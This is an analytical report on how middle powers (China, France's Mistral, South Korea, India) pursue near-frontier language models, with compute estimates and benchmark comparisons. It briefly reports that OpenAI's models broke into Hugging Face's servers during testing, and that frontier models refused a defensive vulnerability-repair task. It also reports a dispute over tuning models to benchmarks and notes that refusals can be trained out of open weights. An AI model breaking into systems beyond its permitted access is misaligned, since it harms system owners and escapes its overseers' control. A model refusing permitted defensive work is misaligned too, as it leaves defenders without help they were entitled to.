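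A model a fifth of R1's size came close to R1 on MATH, but that score alone overstates how good the smaller model was. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for a given GPQA score. The smallest model scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

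A developer that wants a generally capable model can therefore expect much less than the best results suggest. Epoch AI found two other clues. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini was probably several times cheaper to run than GPT-5, yet people preferred the full model only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5-mini did clearly worse on some tests, and distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts. K3.1 Pro's low score on HLE-Diamond would fit this pattern, though it does not show that Moonshot distilled anything. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results in hacking.

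Developers that use distillation still need to do their own reinforcement learning. They also need access to the best models, which the leading developers can restrict. Google, for example, at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it, and that the three routes together are probably not enough to compete at the frontier. It stressed that the evidence was thin and did not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

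The measured lags allow a rough check. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, equally good methods and a budget that grows just as fast, its lag is the time it takes the leader's effective compute to grow tenfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply effective compute by another 2.8 a year, as in the meek-models calculation, the lag should be ten or eleven months. If better methods multiply it by ten instead, as Ho guesses, the lag should be about seven months.

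CAISI's estimate of eight months falls within that range. By that estimate, Chinese developers are about as far behind as one would expect from their lack of compute, and distillation may have done little more than offset other handicaps, such as weaker chips. The British estimate of four to seven months suggests that distillation helped somewhat more. By either estimate, DeepSeek and its successors have stayed several months behind the frontier and have not matched it in all areas.

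### Dependence on American chips

Chinese developers need a steadily growing supply of compute to stay the same distance behind. In April, Epoch AI thought that the compute gap between the United States and China had probably not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap had not either. It expected little narrowing over the next two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can import and China's own chipmakers are behind. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and they can use more copies of better models to speed up their research. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

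Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The US government acted against this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

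Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It is too early to see the rule's effects, but slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a developer's models are eight months behind the frontier when released, it is 14 months behind just before its next release if it releases every six months, and 20 months behind if it releases once a year.

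A middle power on good terms with Washington could buy the chips that Moonshot has to rent abroad. It would still need a budget on the scale of the Chinese developers', and that budget would have to grow as fast as those of the leading developers. A tenth of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026 is about $4 billion a year.

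## France: Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral AI is the best-funded private effort to build large language models in a middle power. It raised about $4 billion in 2026, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at the time. Unlike DeepSeek, it can buy Nvidia's best chips. A former Google DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Its science team has grown from three people to about 300, twice the size of the team DeepSeek had when it built V3. In October 2026, Mistral released Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far.

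### The model and its training run

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It accepts text and images but produces only text. Mistral opened a preview to developers on October 6 and released the weights on October 29, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took about two months. The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union, but little else is known about it. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which predates Large 4, gave the company a score of zero for disclosing the main sources of user data in its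 training.

Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens, so the formula used for V3 cannot give a firm figure. The chips and the training time allow a rough estimate instead. A Grace Blackwell chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If Mistral got the same 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity as DeepSeek did, the total is:

3,800 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.23 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

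This estimate may be too high, because that much compute could train the model on 77 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Zhipu used for GLM-5. If Mistral used as many tokens as Zhipu, the main run took only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips may have spent part of the two months on other work, or Mistral may have used slower 16-bit arithmetic.

Around 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore a reasonable guess. That is about three times V3's compute, a tenth of the threshold for a frontier developer, and a hundredth of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. Almost any middle power could have afforded to rent the chips. Two months on 3,800 chips is 5.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $22 million even at twice the rent DeepSeek assumed.

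### Money and chips

Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, came out in December 2025. It had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips (Mistral, 2025). Large 4's cluster had only about a quarter more chips, but a Grace Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H200, so total computing power about tripled in ten months. Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, or nearly fourfold in ten months, so Mistral almost kept pace if its two training runs were equally long.

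Mistral has since had many more chips to work with. Mukherjee and Marchandon reported for Reuters in March 2026 that it had raised $830 million in debt to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the seven lenders, confirms the sum and identifies the chips as GB300s, from the Grace Blackwell family. It describes the deal as Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips, meaning the lenders must rely mainly on the project, not the whole company, for repayment. The price comes to about $60,000 per chip, including installation and running costs.

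The 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 may have been part of this purchase. All 13,800 chips together have about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s, somewhat less than the about 50,000 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer may have shared by early 2025, even though Mistral has free access to the chip market. The site at New Carlisle has twenty times Mistral's computing power.

Mistral is a private company, but governments are helping to fund it. In September it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion (Mistral, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). The South Korean company Samsung led the round, and a European Commission fund co-led it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The March lenders included Bpifrance, France's public investment bank.

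The new money would cover Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for about a month. Mistral also has to pay staff and serve customers.

Mistral's plans for data centres suggest that it will struggle to keep pace with the leaders. The chips near Paris brought its capacity to 44 megawatts, and it wants 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. VentureBeat reported that Mistral plans a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis for running models and a site in Sweden with Nvidia's next generation of chips. In August Mistral announced that it would build up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, partly by getting large European companies to commit to buying capacity years in advance.

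Mistral's power capacity would therefore grow about 2.7-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.7-fold a year after that. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, but after 2027 they would have to become almost three times as efficient every year for Mistral's compute to grow fivefold a year. If the leaders keep up their present pace, Mistral's lag will probably lengthen. The full gigawatt would only equal the capacity Amazon already runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle.

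### Coding, cyber defence and general ability

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called it the best in cybersecurity too (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The coding claim is roughly right, but Mistral's own charts don't support the cybersecurity claim.

| Test | Large 4, preview | Large 4, as released | Other models |
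|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 38 | – | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 39; Kimi K3: 44; Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| The same index, version 5 | 25 | 26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3: 32; Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 28% | 41% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 31%; GLM-5.3: 40%; Claude Mythos 5.1: 61% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough to accept) | – | 19.7% | GLM-5.3: 17.8%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 19.3% |
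| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 50% | 51% | GLM-5.3: 36%; Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 56%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 57% |

Large 4's coding results were level with those of the best Chinese models whose weights were available that day. It scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Mistral called this "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, though Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task. In blind comparisons that Mistral reported, graders preferred Large 4's code 64% of the time against GLM-5.3 and 22% of the time against Claude Opus 5.5.

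Small leads like these depend on how the test is set up. Mistral had reported 49.8% for the preview on the Coding Agent Index, so the improved model scored slightly lower than the preview, presumably because the test had changed. On DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, Mistral reported 62% for the preview and 61% for GLM-5.3. Franzen found that the public leaderboard, which uses each model's best published configuration, showed different results. Mistral's lead on Terminal-Bench ended about a week later, when Moonshot released the weights of the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro.

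In cybersecurity, Large 4's most impressive result is 82%, the highest score of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so, as *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is more skilled. A willing model is still more useful to a defender than one that refuses. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic's models refused to help with much of the response, and Hugging Face's team switched to an open Chinese model.

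Large 4 was much weaker on general ability. The preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to the Taiwanese news report *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (蕃新聞, 2026). It scored below open models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). When Artificial Analysis gave more weight to private tests later that month, the preview's score fell to 25, the same as Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA. This largely undermines Mistral's claim to be well ahead of every American open model, at least outside coding and security.

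The extra reinforcement learning raised the Terminal-Bench score by 13 points but the general index by only one. Three weeks of training on practical tasks evidently did much less for the knowledge and scientific reasoning that the index also tests.

### How close this is to the frontier

Large 4 did not match the frontier. It was 32 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 when its weights came out.

Large 4's lag is harder to measure, but it was probably more than six months. Kimi K3 still scored higher than Large 4 on the old index in October. When K3 came out in July, it had only matched GPT-5.5, a model from April, so Large 4 was below a level the frontier had reached half a year earlier. It is unknown whether Mistral can hold a steady lag, because showing that would take several models measured on the same scale.

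The evidence that a middle power can reach a fixed capability level is much better. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench's hacking exercises. GPT-5, one of the best models of August 2025, solved 73.5% in CAISI's tests. The two tests may have differed, but the gap between the scores is large, and Mistral passed GPT-5's score within 14 months. Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in Mistral's tests, but anyone can download its weights and, as Maier notes, train the refusals away.

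### What Mistral took from DeepSeek

Large 4 clearly resembles DeepSeek's V3. Both models send each token to one shared expert and to one in 32 of their specialised experts (4 of 128 in Large 4 and 8 of 256 in V3). Mistral may have started from that design and made the experts fewer and larger.

Mistral did not need DeepSeek to learn the general mixture-of-experts approach, because it had released its own Mixtral models before V3 existed. R1's published training method may have helped more, but most developers had adopted some version of it by 2026. There is no sound basis for quantifying DeepSeek's contribution.

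The published methods probably made Large 4 better and cheaper, but they probably did not bring Mistral closer to Zhipu or Moonshot, which had read the same papers.

DeepSeek also made Mistral's business harder. Mistral had attracted developers with free open models, and then DeepSeek offered better ones. Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform* argues that this pushed Mistral towards installing and supporting models on customers' own computers. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it fits what Mistral now sells.

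### Selling control

Mistral still promises to build "the world's most capable models" and release them openly. But its main argument to customers is that they need control over their AI, and that having the right model for each job matters more than one model's top score. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a mix of large general models, small specialised ones for jobs such as reading documents, and custom models trained on a customer's own data. Most of Mistral's customers already run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts.

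This argument grew stronger in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its best models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the main request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, who fear losing access to closed models. A bank that has downloaded Large 4 can keep running it whatever the US government decides. The bank may also lose little by using a model that is a year behind for work such as processing claims or translating documents, where accuracy can improve only so far.

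Chinese open models weaken this argument because they offer the same control, and several are better. They were also cheaper than the preview of Large 4, which Artificial Analysis found cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called this cost the model's biggest flaw. Mistral says the released version needs fewer tokens, which should narrow the difference.

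Stock answered that companies may not be able to trust Chinese models, because China could restrict their export or someone could alter a model to leak secrets. The worry about leaks is reasonable. Export restrictions would affect only future models, since by Stock's own reasoning nobody can cut off access to weights that are already public. Mistral seems fairly comfortable with Chinese models, as it announced in August that it would offer Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to customers on its own servers.

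That decision makes commercial sense. A government could likewise get most of the control Mistral describes by running other people's open models on its own computers, without training any itself. It would then depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing their weights. Mistral gives European governments some protection if those companies stop, but it still trains and runs its models on Nvidia's chips, and the US government can restrict the supply of new chips.

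## South Korea: the state-backed model competition

South Korea's government set up a competition in which it supplies companies with Nvidia chips and eliminates teams until two are left, whereas in France governments help to fund a private company. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the competition in June 2025. The goal was a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

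The ministry began with five teams. In January 2026 it eliminated those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then added a team led by Motif Technologies, a small start-up, through an extra selection. Motif competed in the second round against LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom and another start-up, Upstage. On August 18 the ministry cut Motif, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

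The other three are now in the final round. The ministry had planned to choose the two winners by the end of 2026, but in October it said it expected to choose them in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). By October it had also decided that the competition would not produce a frontier model and announced a separate, much larger programme to attempt one.

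### Why the highest-scoring model lost

The second round was scored out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, 25 from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by a Korean state agency, the NIA. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points for each team's strategy, results and likely benefit to the country. They also checked that each team had met a minimum standard of independent development. Users awarded the last 25 points, with 15 based on ratings from 49 heads of AI start-ups and 10 on ratings from 185 members of the public. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes the method.

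At first, the ministry published only part of the results. Motif asked for all of them, and the other teams agreed. The table combines the scores in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, with the index scores that the Korean news service Edaily reported in August.

| Team and model | Index score (version 4.1.1) | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
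| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry said Motif 3's score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and was the highest for any model outside the United States and China. The ranking probably counts each developer once, because OpenAI alone had at least two models above 47.

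This lead gave Motif only a small advantage in the competition. The ministry seems to have converted index scores directly into points, so Motif's 47 out of 100 earned it 11.9 points out of 25. Its 12-point lead over SK Telecom on the index therefore became a lead of about 3 points in the competition. Motif lost part of that lead on the NIA's tests, another 2.2 points in the experts' scores and 5 in the users' scores.

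The published scores suggest that the users' ratings were decisive, although Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said it was hard to call any one category decisive. Without those ratings, LG would have come last with 50.1 points out of 75, and Motif would have come second with 51.7, a tenth of a point behind Upstage.

Ryu called Motif's technology world-class but said the company did somewhat worse on usability and on how widely people could apply the model. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for building its model into Daum, a Korean web portal. A big mobile operator like SK Telecom has an advantage on such criteria, however good its model is. The criteria are reasonable for a project meant to spread AI through industry and public services, but they are a poor way to find the developer most likely to get close to the frontier.

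### The dispute over tuning to benchmarks

During the evaluation, a dispute broke out over "benchmaxing", which means optimising a model for a known test format or type of question. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm said it had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model does well on the test material but not on new problems of the same kind. The ministry therefore left the matter out of the scores, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

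That finding does not rule out training aimed at the test. A developer can choose training problems that resemble a public test's questions without copying any of them, and this is hard to detect from outside.

The Korean agency's tests give little evidence on whether Motif was tuned to the index. Motif scored about 12.7 out of 15 on them, slightly below the average of 13.05, even though it was far ahead on the index. Tuning could produce that pattern, but so could tests that were too easy to separate the four models, and the highest score was only 13.4. Motif 3 also led the other Korean models in six of the index's nine categories, according to Kim (2026), so luck or over-preparation on a single test cannot explain its lead.

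### Motif 3 and Mistral Large 4

In October, some reports called the preview of Mistral Large 4 the best model outside the United States and China, though it had scored only 38. That score isn't directly comparable with Motif 3's 47 in August, because Artificial Analysis had changed its index in between. Motif 3's score came from version 4.1.1, published on August 13. Mistral's came from version 4.3, on which models that had done well before scored lower.

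Kimi K3 fell from 57 in July to 44 under version 4.3, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Motif 3 would have scored about 34 in October if it fell by the same 13 points, or about 36 if it fell by the same proportion. Either score would put it slightly behind Mistral's preview, so both claims could have been true when people made them.

The index has since moved to version 5, and Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교* now uses version 5.0.1, on which Large 4 scores 26. Mistral's preview lost 13 points in the latest revision, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only 9. A loss in that range would leave Motif 3 between 21 and 27, but this estimate is extrapolated from other companies' models and is too imprecise to rank Motif 3 against Large 4.

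South Korea's position is stronger when judged by its number of developers. On August 26, Artificial Analysis called the country a clear third in AI after the United States and China, Edaily reported. Upstage also had a commercial model, Solar Pro 4, which scored 42. France has only Mistral near that level.

Third place was still far behind Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 in June on nearly the same version of the index. Motif 3 reached 78% of that score and K-EXAONE 2.0 reached 52%, compared with the project's target of 95%. These percentages depend on how hard the tests are, so they only loosely measure whether a team met the target, but no reasonable reading would put any of the four models at 95%.

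The lag looks better when measured in time. Motif 3 scored a little higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro had in June, and CAISI had rated V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5. By August GPT-5 was a year old, so Motif 3's lag was probably somewhat less than a year. The other three Korean models were further behind.

### What 1,000 chips can train

The government increased its supply of chips for the final round to about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, from around 768 in the first half of the year. The announcement could mean 1,000 chips for each team or 1,000 shared among all three, a threefold difference in each team's compute.

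The cost shows that each team has about 1,000 chips, rather than a share of 1,000. A ministry official put the support at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in all, based on renting the chips for six months. At the exchange rate of about 1,350 won to the dollar used in Korean press reports, 40 billion won is about $30 million. If each team has 1,000 chips, the rent is about $6.80 per chip per hour. That is high compared with the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, but a B200 is more than twice as fast. If the three teams shared the 1,000 chips, the rent would be about $20 per chip per hour, which is not believable. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, later told parliament that the project gives each company about 1,000 chips, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

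A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If a team gets 40% of that in practice and keeps all its chips busy for six months, the total is:

1,000 chips × 182.5 days × 86,400 seconds × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic and DeepSeek's 23% utilisation, the total would be similar, at about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with DeepSeek V3 |
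|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, main run | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| One Korean team's state-supplied chips, six months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Threshold for a frontier developer | 10²⁶ | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as reported | nearly 10²⁷ | 300 |

So each remaining team could train a model with about four times V3's compute. That is a seventh of the threshold and about a seventieth of the compute used in the largest reported run. It is close to the rough estimate for Mistral Large 4.

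A team that spent half its time on experiments would have about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP left for the final run, twice V3's total. The companies may add their own chips, which would raise these numbers, perhaps by a lot for LG or SK Telecom.

Motif had fewer resources. It joined the project in February and released its model in July. If it had 768 chips for those five months and no others, it could have used at most about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including experiments. For a small start-up to get within about a year of the frontier with that much compute is the closest any middle power has come to repeating what DeepSeek did. But Motif could read DeepSeek's papers and learn from many strong open models, and it's unclear how much either helped.

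The project has been cheap by the field's standards. 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the spending by September at 200 billion won, or about $150 million. Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure every day and a half.

### LG's case for larger models

LG AI Research had the lowest index score of the four, but it defended its decision to build a much larger model. Lim Woo-hyung, the institute's co-head, said LG had to do this to compete with frontier models on equal terms, because small models alone can hardly narrow the technical gap with the big foreign companies. LG therefore wants to build models as large as theirs that perform as well or better. Lim conceded that LG's improvement since the first round might look modest, but called this a stage of technical testing that LG had to go through (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지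 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

SK Telecom also chose to build a large model. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, and its average score on 14 benchmarks is 32 percentage points higher. A gain that large probably came more from better training than from the one-third increase in parameters.

The second-round results do not support the case for size. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the two start-ups beat both large companies on the index with models less than half as big. In the same month, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 52, according to Willison. That was five points more than Motif 3 and one less than the newest version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters.

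Lim could still be right about the frontier, where compute explained most of the best models' performance in the 809-model study. Qwen's small size also does not mean it was cheap to create. But LG needs more compute, and a larger model is only one way to use it. On a fixed supply of 1,000 chips, a larger model gets less training per parameter.

Qwen's score is also a problem for the project's commercial purpose. A Korean company can download that model and run it on far less hardware than A.X K2 needs. According to iNews24, Bae acknowledged in September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and said the project should next aim for models that people choose to use rather than a few more benchmark points.

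### The separate frontier programme

By the end of September the Korean press was reporting that the government might abandon the competition. Bae denied this, and in early October the ministry announced that the competition would continue alongside a new programme for frontier AI. Ryu said that both the government and the companies thought the race had changed completely since April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. Bae argued that countries with frontier AI could pull much further ahead of those without it, and gave cybersecurity as one reason for needing it. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon disputed that the situation had changed, writing that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

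The ministry had asked the competing companies whether giving each of them more chips would close the gap. They said it would not, and that the country would have to concentrate its resources. Ryu concluded that a developer cannot keep up with the frontier with 1,000 chips.

The government has set aside 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, to invest in return for shares. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won is expected to go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, one generation newer than the B200, and 800 billion won to training data. This comes to about $290,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral paid per GB300, including installation and running costs. Either the money also has to cover buildings, power and several years of operation, or the government will get more chips than it has announced, as Bae's mention of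 10,000 "or more" would allow.

Private investors also have to contribute. At a parliamentary hearing on October 23, the lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies. That is about $12 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four months.

Park worried that such a large company would enjoy a monopoly, and that the government would pressure firms to invest. Bae said the ministry had first considered giving the work to the competition's two winners, but decided against it because giving the same companies ten times as many chips would look like favouritism. Bidding will now be open, including to companies that lost the competition or never entered it, so Motif may get another chance. At the time of the hearing, the government had not decided whether to create a special company for the programme.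 Ryu expected to invite bids once parliament approved the budget in December, and the programme should begin in March 2027.

Its goal is less ambitious than its name suggests. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, reports that Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies. Ryu thought that South Korea could use state money and matching private investment to aim for a model nearly as good as China's best open ones. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported a bolder aim of overtaking the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Even that aim amounts to staying several months behind the frontier.

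Experts doubted that the two programmes could coexist. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeded, and wondered whether the older project would then still be needed. Bae answered that industry does not always need the largest model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. Mistral makes much the same case to its customers, and it is convincing for many uses. But it does not explain why the government should pay for smaller models separately, since a developer with a strong large model can usually distil cheaper ones from it.

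Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to say what the new programme should achieve and how long it would take, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." Compute estimates support his point. Even if Vera Rubin chips were no faster than B200s, 10,000 of them could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, taking a Korean developer past the 10²⁶ threshold, which no middle power has yet crossed. But if training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2027. Even if the Korean chips were three times as fast as the B200, a six-month run would use less than a tenth of that.

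## India and the United Arab Emirates: two national programmes

South Korea's ministry concluded that no developer could keep up with the frontier on 1,000 chips. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) face other constraints. India has many software engineers but a modest budget. The UAE has ample money and energy, but it needs permission from the US government to fill its data centres with American chips.

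### India's plan for its own DeepSeek

India had a national AI programme before R1 existed. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.2 billion, roughly a third of what South Korea has set aside for its frontier programme. DeepSeek made the mission more urgent. Ten days after R1's release, the technology ministry asked companies to propose foundation models and received 67 proposals, according to the newsletter article *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised several Indian models within eight to ten months, as Aryan (2025) reported in *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*. The Deccan Herald reported that Vaishnaw thought four to six months was possible.

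The Indian government argued that it already had the chips it needed. In March 2025 its Press Information Bureau put the mission's 18,693 chips at nearly nine times DeepSeek's capacity. That is about the ratio of 18,693 to the 2,048 chips that trained V3, which compares all the chips India had lined up for its researchers with those used for a single training run. DeepSeek and its parent company may have shared about 50,000 chips, in which case India had far fewer.

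The pool grew to more than 34,000 chips by May 2025, according to NeGD, a government agency, and to 38,000 by early 2026. Cloud companies supply the chips, which are not in one big cluster, and the state subsidises time on them. Hsiao, writing for DIGITIMES, counted ten suppliers for the first 18,693 chips.

The government also divided its support among many developers. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 large and 8 small, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It had also approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is only about three times what DeepSeek used for V3's official training run, and enough to run 38,000 chips for ten days. The total may exclude the chips lent to the foundation-model developers, which the government seems to count separately.

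### Sarvam's models

The start-up Sarvam AI has gone furthest. It built an early model, Sarvam M, on the French model Mistral Small. In February 2026 it announced Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which it had trained from scratch in India on the mission's chips. The announcement came two or three months after Vaishnaw's deadline.

Sarvam clearly made use of DeepSeek's published work. In Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company lists compressed attention, an adjustable number that helps spread tokens evenly across the experts, and a version of GRPO among its methods. Sarvam 105B has about 10 billion active parameters, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

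6 × (10 × 10⁹ parameters) × (12 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a fifth of V3's compute and less than a thousandth of the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. At V3's price per unit of compute, it would have cost around $1.2 million, or a thousandth of the mission's budget.

India had enough chips to train a much larger model. Its first batch included about 13,000 H100s. Running together at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could have finished the main training run for Sarvam 105B in less than two days. In two months they could have done about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably more than Mistral used for Large 4. No developer could have used them this way, because the chips were in different companies' data centres. But India's models are small partly because the government spread its chips so thinly.

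Sarvam's own tests make the 105B model look competitive with other open models of its size. Independent tests were less kind.

| Test | Tester | Sarvam 105B | Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Sarvam | 88.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | Sarvam | 78.7% | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Sarvam | 45.0% | 57.6% | 50.6% |
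| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work) | Artificial Analysis | 1.5% | 20.5% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

Sarvam reported that its larger model beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 tests, but the model scored five points lower than GLM-4.5-Air on the index. It was also behind gpt-oss-120B; both competitors were mid-sized open models from the summer of 2025. Sarvam's smaller model scored 12. GPT-5.5 scored 60 later that month, so India's best model was much further from the frontier than South Korea's Motif 3 would be in August. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also found that both Sarvam models tended to answer factual questions they should have declined, and often got them wrong.

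### Indian languages as the aim

The mission always had aims besides matching the frontier, which may not have been its main aim. Hsiao reported in February 2025 that the planned models were meant to suit India's languages and cultures. A year later, the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) called for models trained on Indian languages and local data.

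Sarvam has some evidence of success here. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, each in its native script and in the Latin letters that people often use in messages. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of its comparisons with other models. However, Sarvam designed the test and chose the opponents. It also relied on American AI for the marking, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 writing the reference answers. An independent test could easily give a different result, as one did for general ability.

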